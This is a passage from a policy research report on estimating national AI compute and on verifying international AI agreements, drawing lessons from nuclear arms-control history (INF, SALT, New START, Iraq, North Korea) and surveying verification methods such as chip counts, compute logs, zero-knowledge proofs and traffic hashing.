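Even without a government order, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to publish less. ChinaTalk notes that some have begun to close their models to make money. But a secret state project would have trouble finding staff, because China has few leading AI researchers and they know one another.

### How developers divide their chips

A developer's accounts can show roughly how it divides its compute between research and customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers. Before the filing, Epoch AI had to estimate the company's 2025 spending from press reports, at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion (40%) for serving customers. For OpenAI in 2024, press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that serving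 accounted for about 31%.

These shares are close enough to suggest that a leading American developer spends most of its compute on research and training, but they don't show what the research is. Final training runs, which produce the released models, use only a small part of that compute. At the Chinese company MiniMax, they used about 12% of research and development compute in 2025, excluding its video models, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Epoch AI found a similar share at OpenAI. An analyst who worked out the training compute of every released model would therefore miss most of the compute the developer spent on research and training.

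Financial accounts also go out of date quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in the previous six months. A company growing that fast could completely change how it divides its spending before the next filing.

The split for a whole country is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. The rest belongs to thousands of other users, few of whom report how they use it. Of the Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026, but they are much smaller than ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei.

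### Military use

Outsiders know least about military use. An army can run a finished model on a few hundred chips, and chips in an ordinary commercial data center look the same whoever the customer is. Even a military program with 100,000 H100e would be less than 4% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China. The 90% interval for that estimate is 3 million H100e wide, so outsiders could not tell from the national count whether such a program exists.

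Purchase records reveal only fragments. C4ADS, for example, traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, most of which have ties to the state and its defense industry. ChinaTalk thinks it would be quite easy to hide a government system among the companies now training and using AI. China has experience with such secrecy, having kept its early nuclear, missile and satellite work highly classified. Some of the researchers could not speak about it until decades later.

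### Secret gains in efficiency

Better methods have the same effect as more chips:

Effective compute = computing capacity × efficiency of the methods

A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the operations has in effect doubled its chips, but satellite images and customs records won't show the gain. Chinese developers would need methods seven times as efficient to cancel out the American advantage in compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about sevenfold. A hidden gain that large would probably soon show up in their released models, though a twofold gain would be much easier to miss.

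Even close inspection can leave a wide range of estimates for how fast a company is improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal training data and staff interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Rates of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index alone was 1.9 times, but other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

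METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so better ways of working must explain most of it. METR subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. An outsider who tracked only Anthropic's chips would have missed this speedup.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that explanation is accurate, Anthropic has methods its rivals lack. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, and METR reported the explanation without endorsing it. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, so the public now knows roughly how fast Anthropic is improving, though very little about the methods it is using.

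### Undeclared sites

An analyst can limit the size of a hidden data center by asking how many chips are missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study for the Existential Risk Observatory, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. (The units are probably H100 equivalents, since the figures match Epoch's totals in that unit.)

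Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that. Smuggled chips could account for much of that million, since Epoch's median estimate for them is 660,000 H100e.

The bound is very loose. A single site with a million H100e would draw about 1 GW, roughly as much as Colossus 2, and would be extremely hard to hide. For one large site, the physical signs set a much lower limit than the chip records do. These signs fade as sites get smaller:

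| Size of site (H100e) | Approximate power | Known data centers at least this large | Can outsiders find it if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Hardly ever from outside |

Smaller sites are harder for analysts to identify because they need less unusual cooling equipment and there are far more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Electricity records are also less helpful, although Parshall's calculations suggest better prospects for detecting small loads where inspectors can see detailed meter readings.

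The 10,000 figure comes from a single test of a program that classified buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to show exactly the size at which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

The threshold also depends on which chips a site uses, because satellites detect the heat from the power those chips draw. At Horinger's efficiency, 10 MW runs about 4,800 H100e, compared with almost 12,000 at Colossus 2's. A hidden site full of Huawei chips would therefore be easier to find than one with the same computing capacity in new Nvidia chips.

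The range is wider if a state deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. How much such a site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four proposals they compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Running at a third of its rated 16-bit speed, a site with 10,000 H100e would pass the lowest limit in under four days but need almost ten years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 H100e could reach the highest in about a year.

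Secret gains in efficiency make this problem worse. When a dangerous model takes fewer operations to train, an agreement needs to lower its limit on training, and smaller sites can then exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites.

### Unequal visibility

Outsiders can learn more about American hardware than Chinese hardware, but the reverse is true for models. American permits and securities filings account for much of the difference in hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing revealed plans to set up its own data centers. Huawei and ByteDance are not listed and don't have to file such documents. Chinese analysts can therefore check estimates of American compute against the companies' own figures, while American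 analysts studying China often have to rely on images and sales estimates, which left a fourfold range in the estimate for Horinger.

Unlike with hardware, outsiders can learn more about Chinese models than American ones, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing weights and papers. If the Chinese government restricted releases, outsiders would lose their best source of information about Chinese AI and would still know little about its hardware. The US government could not as easily reduce what American companies reveal about their data centers, because investors and local residents also depend on that information.

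Satellite images partly make up for China's missing records, but access to them isn't guaranteed. In 2026 Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the world's land every day, withheld images of conflict zones. Such limits have not stopped the study of Chinese data centers, and Epoch AI still had sharp images of Horinger from August 2026. But in a crisis over Taiwan, satellite companies might well withhold images of China. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images would still show new buildings, but they are too coarse for counting cooling fans. Governments with their own satellites would keep their access, so the gap between what they and the public can see would widen.

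### What spying may add

Spies could fill many of these gaps. If journalists could find more than two dozen people willing to discuss secret models, a foreign intelligence service could probably recruit some. A spy might learn how strong an internal model is, how a company divides its chips or which new method worked. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders would struggle to judge the danger of such a theft, because they don't know what the best unreleased models can do.

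Nobody outside the intelligence services can measure how much those services learn. The public hears mainly about spies who are caught, such as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Estimating the total would require knowing what share are caught, and there is even less evidence for that than for the share of smuggling that is detected. Official statements don't help much. The White House official's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand could have come from intercepted messages, a company's records or rumor. A government may also understate what it knows to protect its sources, or exaggerate it to mislead a rival.

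## What did inspections add to satellite intelligence in nuclear arms control?

How much inspections add depends on how much a government already knows about a rival from satellites and spies. For several nuclear weapons programs, we can now compare what a government believed with what it later found. Satellites were good at counting large, fixed installations with a distinctive appearance. They were much worse at tracking stored missiles, plutonium and the number of warheads on a missile, and declarations and inspections sometimes changed those figures severalfold.

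### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, include a comparison of the projections that American intelligence made the following winter with the launchers the Soviets really had:

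| Date | Agreed projection | Air Force projection | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The agreed projection of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had started from what one or two factories could produce, without knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Estimates of AI chip production based on component supply can go wrong in the same way, since they give the most a company could make.

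Some CIA analysts suspected a mistake. Judging by American experience, they thought a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of construction on that scale. The Air Force, which stood to gain a larger budget if the threat was judged to be greater, replied that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. By April 1960, a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

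To settle the argument, the United States had to show that missiles were absent, which meant photographing nearly everywhere they could be. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. Analysts had learned from the test range what a launch site looked like, so they could recognize one elsewhere or rule it out. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported in the spring of 1961 that only a few ICBMs were operational.

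The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate that followed in September. That estimate lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still believed there were about 50. American intelligence had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Even the new range was too high, but the estimate correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The same evidence did not change the estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range launchers, but it made analysts much more confident in it. By October 1963, still without any inspections, they had identified 18 ICBM complexes and could tell finished launchers from those under construction, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

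### SALT and the limits of counting from space

The SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 relied on satellite intelligence. SALT I limited launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count those but couldn't count missiles in a warehouse. The Soviet Union didn't have to declare its forces, and its negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet forces.

SALT II also limited missiles with several warheads. A satellite can't see inside a missile's nose, so the two sides agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The negotiators didn't need inspectors because they limited only what satellites could see or what a counting rule like this could settle. Spare missiles remained outside the limits.

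*The Verification Issue*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that senators' doubts about verification helped doom SALT II. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan probably mattered at least as much, since President Carter responded by asking the Senate to put the treaty aside.

### The INF declaration

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those in storage. Each side therefore had to declare its missiles and where it kept them. The Soviet figures in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) were much higher than the Western counts that the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* published at the signing:

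| Soviet missiles | Published Western count | Declared as deployed | Declared in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | 553 | 470 | 826 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 130 to 140 | 387 | 926 |

For intermediate-range missiles, the published count was fairly close to the number deployed but a third below the declared total. For shorter-range missiles, the declared total was about seven times the published count. Half of all declared missiles were not deployed and so were not at the launch positions that satellites watched.

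Even US agencies with access to secret intelligence disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file, contains a newspaper report on the agencies' estimates for the SS-20, the three-warhead missile that most worried NATO. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600, and the Defense Intelligence Agency 1,000 to 1,200. The Soviet Union declared 650, which was outside both ranges. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it gives a plausible reason for much of the disagreement: analysts could count launchers but had to guess how many spare missiles went with each one.

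### What the INF inspectors could confirm

A government could lie in a declaration, so inspectors had to check it. By June 1988, when the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had raised its declared total to 1,846 missiles at 130 sites. Twenty American teams visited all the sites in July and August.

The On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections, describes the procedure in an official history reposted in 2019. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in Moscow but didn't say where it wanted to go. It named a base at least four hours after landing, and the Soviets then had nine hours to take the team there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours and look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. The first team spent about eight hours at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, where the Soviets had declared six SS-20s at the signing.

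American and Soviet inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. That is about 99% of the 7,771 the two governments had declared in June. The Soviets had started destroying missiles in July, which may account for some of the difference.

The inspectors could not rule out missiles outside the declared sites. In an interview quoted elsewhere in the Federation of American Scientists copy, General Roland Lajoie, the agency's head, said that it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained in a speech in the CIA file that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that kind of access to American territory. Nitze thought a few hidden missiles would matter little, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain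 bases for them without the United States noticing. Inspectors would check the declared sites while intelligence agencies watched for activity everywhere else.

### Missiles in other countries

The Soviet SS-23 missile exposed a gap in this arrangement. The Pentagon had publicly counted more than 75. Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a critic of the treaty's verification, told Congress in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty took effect.

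Washington asked Moscow about additional SS-23s in East Germany only after an East German news report revealed them in March 1990, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union had sent 72 of the missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing the treaty. If the total was 311, the Pentagon's published figure had covered about a quarter of them, and the declaration raised this to about three-quarters. The inspectors had no mandate to look for the rest, which belonged to countries outside the treaty. Hyde conceded that the transfers might not have broken the treaty's terms but argued that Moscow had withheld facts the United States needed to decide whether to sign.

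INF inspections ended in 2001, so the United States was relying on intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. It released the missile's Russian designation only in late 2017 and further details a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Governments may hesitate to publish secret evidence because it could reveal how they collected it. After an INF inspection, by contrast, both sides signed a report of what the team had counted, so neither could easily dispute the figures later.

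### Iraq's hidden enrichment program

The largest correction came in Iraq. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and they eventually found more than 20.

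Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had given up soon after the Second World War. Few analysts were looking for it. Coalition aircraft had bombed one of the main plants, at Tarmiya, without knowing its purpose.

In June 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence found a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July. However, Iraq had accepted these inspections after losing a war, and an undefeated state would be unlikely to give inspectors such freedom. Earlier visits to declared sites had missed the program entirely.

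### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, all in 1990. Satellite images could show the plant at Yongbyon, but not how often it had run.

Inspectors could sample the plutonium and wipe dust off the equipment to work out when the plutonium had been separated. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes any americium already present, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. About 9% of this form of plutonium has become americium after two years, and about 14% after three. The samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991.

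The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea had left out. It could have been grams, or several kilograms, enough for a bomb. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and American satellite images showed that North Korea had tried to disguise one of them. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had found a discrepancy that satellites could not have detected, but they could not make North Korea explain it.

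### What New START supplied

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side declared its forces twice a year, reported movements and other changes, and could inspect the other 18 times a year. On some visits, inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. By February 2023, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, almost six a day, and conducted 328 inspections.

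Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, data exchanges ended, and the treaty expired three years later. The United States can still see silos, submarines and bombers from space, but it has lost its best check on how many warheads the missiles carry. In its report for 2023, the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, though it saw no sign of a large breach. The old data remain useful for a while but become less reliable as Russia changes its forces.

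Public knowledge also suffers without treaty verification. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2010 that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. The government then published the real number, 5,113. Kristensen's sources include budget documents, images and the data that states disclose under treaties. Good open-source estimates are therefore weaker evidence against the need for verification than they seem, because verification has supplied some of the information behind them.

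### The Chinese silos

Kristensen used a Chinese state television video to locate a missile training area where inflatable domes covered the silos under construction, partly to hide them from satellites. Korda and other researchers later looked for the same kind of dome and, within a single month in 2021, found three new silo fields in northern China. The fields had room for 320 missiles, more than twice the number of Russia's working silos. The American military command in charge of nuclear weapons all but confirmed the discovery. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, writing for Good Authority, think the command had probably known about the sites for a long time and kept quiet to protect its sources.

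The images gave a precise count of the silos but not of the missiles. If each missile carried between one and three warheads, 320 silos could hold from zero to 960 warheads. The nuclear expert James Acton suggested that China might be playing a "shell game", moving missiles among a larger number of silos so that an enemy wouldn't know which to attack. In December 2025, more than four years after the discovery, the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded over 100 of the silos. An inspector allowed to open silos chosen at random could have found out much sooner what share held missiles.

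### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Satellites can spot large data centers, as they can silos, because both are fixed, distinctive and slow to build. Advanced chips, like plutonium, are hard to make and come from very few plants. For both silos and data centers, counting structures doesn't reveal what is inside. An analyst can count the cooling towers at Horinger, as Korda counted silos, and still not know how many chips the site holds. The INF record suggests that the worst errors will involve things kept away from the obvious sites. For AI, these would include the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong and chips held in third countries, as the SS-23s were.

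Nitze's argument about hidden missiles doesn't carry over to AI. A missile force needs test flights and trained crews, which other states can observe. Developers can train and test a model inside one building, and the model can be useful without anyone outside knowing it exists. Because a trained model is a file, a developer could also delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, which the Soviet Union couldn't do with an SS-20 missile.

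SS-20 missiles had no civilian use, so INF inspectors only had to find and count them. Most AI chips have ordinary commercial uses, so inspectors verifying a limit on training would have to learn what the chips are computing, which could also expose a state's methods (the transparency-security trade-off). Under New START, covers placed over warheads let inspectors count them without learning how they worked, but a chip's workload is harder to check without revealing it.

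AI hardware also changes much faster than missile forces did. INF inspectors finished their first round of inspections 90 days after the treaty took effect, and the two countries had three years to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Emberson estimates that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, which would mean growth of about a third in 90 days and about 35-fold in three years. A single declaration of chips would soon be out of date, so an AI agreement would need frequent notifications like New START's.

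## What would verifying an AI agreement reveal that rivals cannot already infer?

Some checks under an AI agreement would reveal little that a rival couldn't already estimate. Counting the chips in a known data center, for example, would mostly refine an estimate that analysts can make from satellite images and sales data. But checking what the chips are computing, testing unreleased models or interviewing staff could reveal things that outsiders have hardly been able to estimate.

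Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. To verify such rules, a state would have to confirm that its rival's declared models came from the training runs the rival describes, that those models have the required properties, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden ones. The proposed checks differ in how much else they disclose:

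| Check | What it discloses | What open sources already give | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and chip counts | Number, type and location of chips | Many large sites, with chip counts often uncertain by a factor of two | Precision, and signs of smuggling |
| On-site inspections | Layout, networking, security and empty racks | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Which chips are inside and how full the site is |
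| Checks on chip use | How much computing goes to training, research and customers | Rough shares for a few companies | Nearly everything about current use |
| Model evaluations | Abilities of internal models | Scores of released models | How strong the unreleased models are |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially anything the staff know | Careers, papers and leaks to journalists | Plans, methods and hidden projects |

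### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start the simplest version of a chip count immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They would also see how the racks are connected, how much room is left and how the operator protects the building. Some of this would be more useful than the count to a rival planning sabotage.

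The types of chips a country has could be more sensitive than the total. A full Chinese declaration would include smuggled Nvidia chips. Subtracting recorded legal sales would show roughly how many were smuggled, which Epoch AI can only estimate at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The number of Ascend chips would similarly narrow the dispute over Huawei's output. A treaty could require only a total in H100 equivalents, but inspectors would still have to identify the chips to confirm it.

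A remote check would reveal much less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to respond, and rates it "Not Invasive". Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

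The delay shows only the chip's general area, which is enough to tell whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there. The United States could try the method on its own chip exports before any treaty exists.

None of this reveals chips that a state left out of its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Declarations would help with that search because inspectors could compare them with the number of chips manufacturers had sold.

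### What an exact count at Horinger would add

Information theory measures such gains in bits. For an estimate like the one for Horinger, each bit cuts the uncertainty in half. Epoch AI's interval for the site, based mainly on its cooling equipment and on Huawei's sales, runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If the errors follow a bell curve in percentage terms, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is:

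ln(141,000 ÷ 36,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.415

Suppose inspectors then produce a count with a 90% interval of plus or minus 2%. Its standard deviation is 0.02 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.012. The gain is:

log₂(0.415 ÷ 0.012) ≈ 5.1 bits

The inspectors would have halved the uncertainty about five times. Before their visit, the top of the range was almost four times the bottom, and afterward it would be 4% above the bottom.

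Rivals would learn much more about Horinger from this, but almost nothing about who is ahead. Colossus 2 has about 1,112,000 H100e, which is eight times the top of Horinger's old interval and 31 times the bottom. The national estimate for China would barely change either, since the whole width of the interval is less than 4% of ChinaTalk's central estimate.

A check on internal models could have the opposite effect. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese developer has an unreleased model better than any American one, and an agreed evaluation would settle the matter. The answer will probably be no, so the expected gain is small:

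0.1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

Even a yes would provide only 3.3 bits of information, fewer than the count at Horinger, but it would reverse the ranking of the two countries' models and might change American policy almost immediately. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a check is, and negotiators need to consider which decisions the answer could change.

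### Checking what the chips are running

To verify a limit on training, inspectors need to know how the chips are used. In compute accounting, the operator logs every job. Inspectors confirm the log, then work out whether the chip time it doesn't account for would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The log may have to be nearly complete. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, Horinger's chips could perform about 8.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Horinger could finish a run of that size in a little over four days, so an operator who accounted for 98% of the year's chip time could still have hidden one. If the limit were 10²⁷, Horinger could not reach it in a year even if the operator accounted for none of the chip time.

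Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could confirm the log using security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power. Inspectors could also rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. The chips' security features could be the most precise, but relying on them would require Chinese inspectors to trust American chips and American inspectors to trust Huawei's.

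A rival would learn from a complete log how a developer divides its compute between research and customers, how often it runs experiments and perhaps how many of them fail. Outsiders have good figures for that split at only a few companies. Rerunning a job requires its code and data, which contain the methods a developer most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rerun jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall order".

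### Testing internal models and questioning staff

An agreement might require safety tests before a developer uses or releases a powerful model. The inspector must be sure that the tested model is the one in use, and the developer that nobody copies it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined state.

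The scores would fill a large gap in public knowledge, because outsiders have such figures only for Anthropic. Still, inspectors would test only the models they knew about. A state could submit a weaker model and hide a stronger one, so the tests would have to be combined with checks on chip use.

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 300 people, the chance that at least one does so is:

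1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With only 30 people, the chance is 26%. A government hiding a violation would try to keep the group small and choose its members carefully, which would lower the chance further.

It is hard to limit what an interview discloses. An engineer who reports a forbidden training run may also describe the technique that made it work. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower reports to be narrow in scope and confidential. Interviews and whistleblowers would matter even more under an agreement that restricted research itself, since a new idea leaves fewer physical traces than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying such an agreement, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organizations that have declared risky work.

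### The transparency-security trade-off

A state can show inspectors too little to convince its rival, or so much that the rival could exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state could build a new weapon and the other watches for it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of getting the weapon. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will keep to a deal if:

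[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

*S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for keeping it. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

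Suppose the chance of success is 20%, the cost is 0.5 and the reward is 5. The rival needs to detect at least 12.5% of failed attempts if the weapon is worth 10, and at least 62.5% if it is worth 20. States need much better monitoring when they expect a technology to be decisive.

Satellites and spies may already provide enough detection, in which case the states can make a deal without inspections, as they did in SALT I. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to let its rival see more. Greater openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show the rival how to win a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the states can deter cheating without exceeding that level. The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would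 always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programs, because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

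The model assumes that a rival would find out if a state succeeded. This fits AI poorly, because a state could train a much stronger AI system and use it in secret. If the rival detects successes no more often than failures, the required detection rates in the example rise from 12.5% to 30% and from 62.5% to 70%.

The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one and when the same building holds other secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI computing between missile silos, which are distinctive and easy to see, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large group of AI chips is as visible as a factory, but it may serve customers, researchers and the military at once. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn which sites do national-security work and how quickly the country could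 assemble more compute.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect broad limits on AI to fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about an agreement that bans only developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think developing it would require the largest data centers, which a state could keep separate from the chips its military uses. But they acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

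NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, rejects the comparison between AI and weapons. It argues that governments can't count and cap AI because it is a general-purpose technology, and that the real contest is over chips, factories and skilled people. That is a good reason to doubt a limit on "AI" as such, but a weaker objection to a limit on very large training runs, which still need many chips running at once.

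### Answers without the underlying data

If the trade-off comes from what inspectors learn by accident, engineers can try to give them only the answer they need. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes how American nuclear laboratories developed information barriers to do this. An information barrier takes a detailed measurement of a warhead but keeps the data inside protected electronics, which both sides have to trust, so that an inspector can learn whether the warhead is genuine without learning its design.

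One option for AI is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys what developers can prove this way. They can prove that a particular model produced a given output, or that each step of a training run used the data and parameters they committed to beforehand. They can also prove that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation this requires doesn't grow with the length of the training run. Proving every step of training takes a lot of computation. A valid proof about a declared run also can't show that the developer has no undeclared runs.

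*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes to close that gap by recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. A device on the cables to the outside world computes hashes of the traffic, which are short digital fingerprints that identify the data but can't in practice be used to reconstruct it. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation and checks the result.

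The inspector doesn't need to check every record. If 0.1% of them are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The operator can also confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, because a passive splitter sends the operator a copy of the light in the outgoing fiber. Neither side therefore has to trust the other's processors. This matters because no known test can guarantee that a chip is free of hidden flaws planted by a capable state.

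The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the cables, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work. Guards would have to make sure there was no other connection, and the design doesn't cover hidden data centers. The operator would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, creating an archive that spies would badly want.

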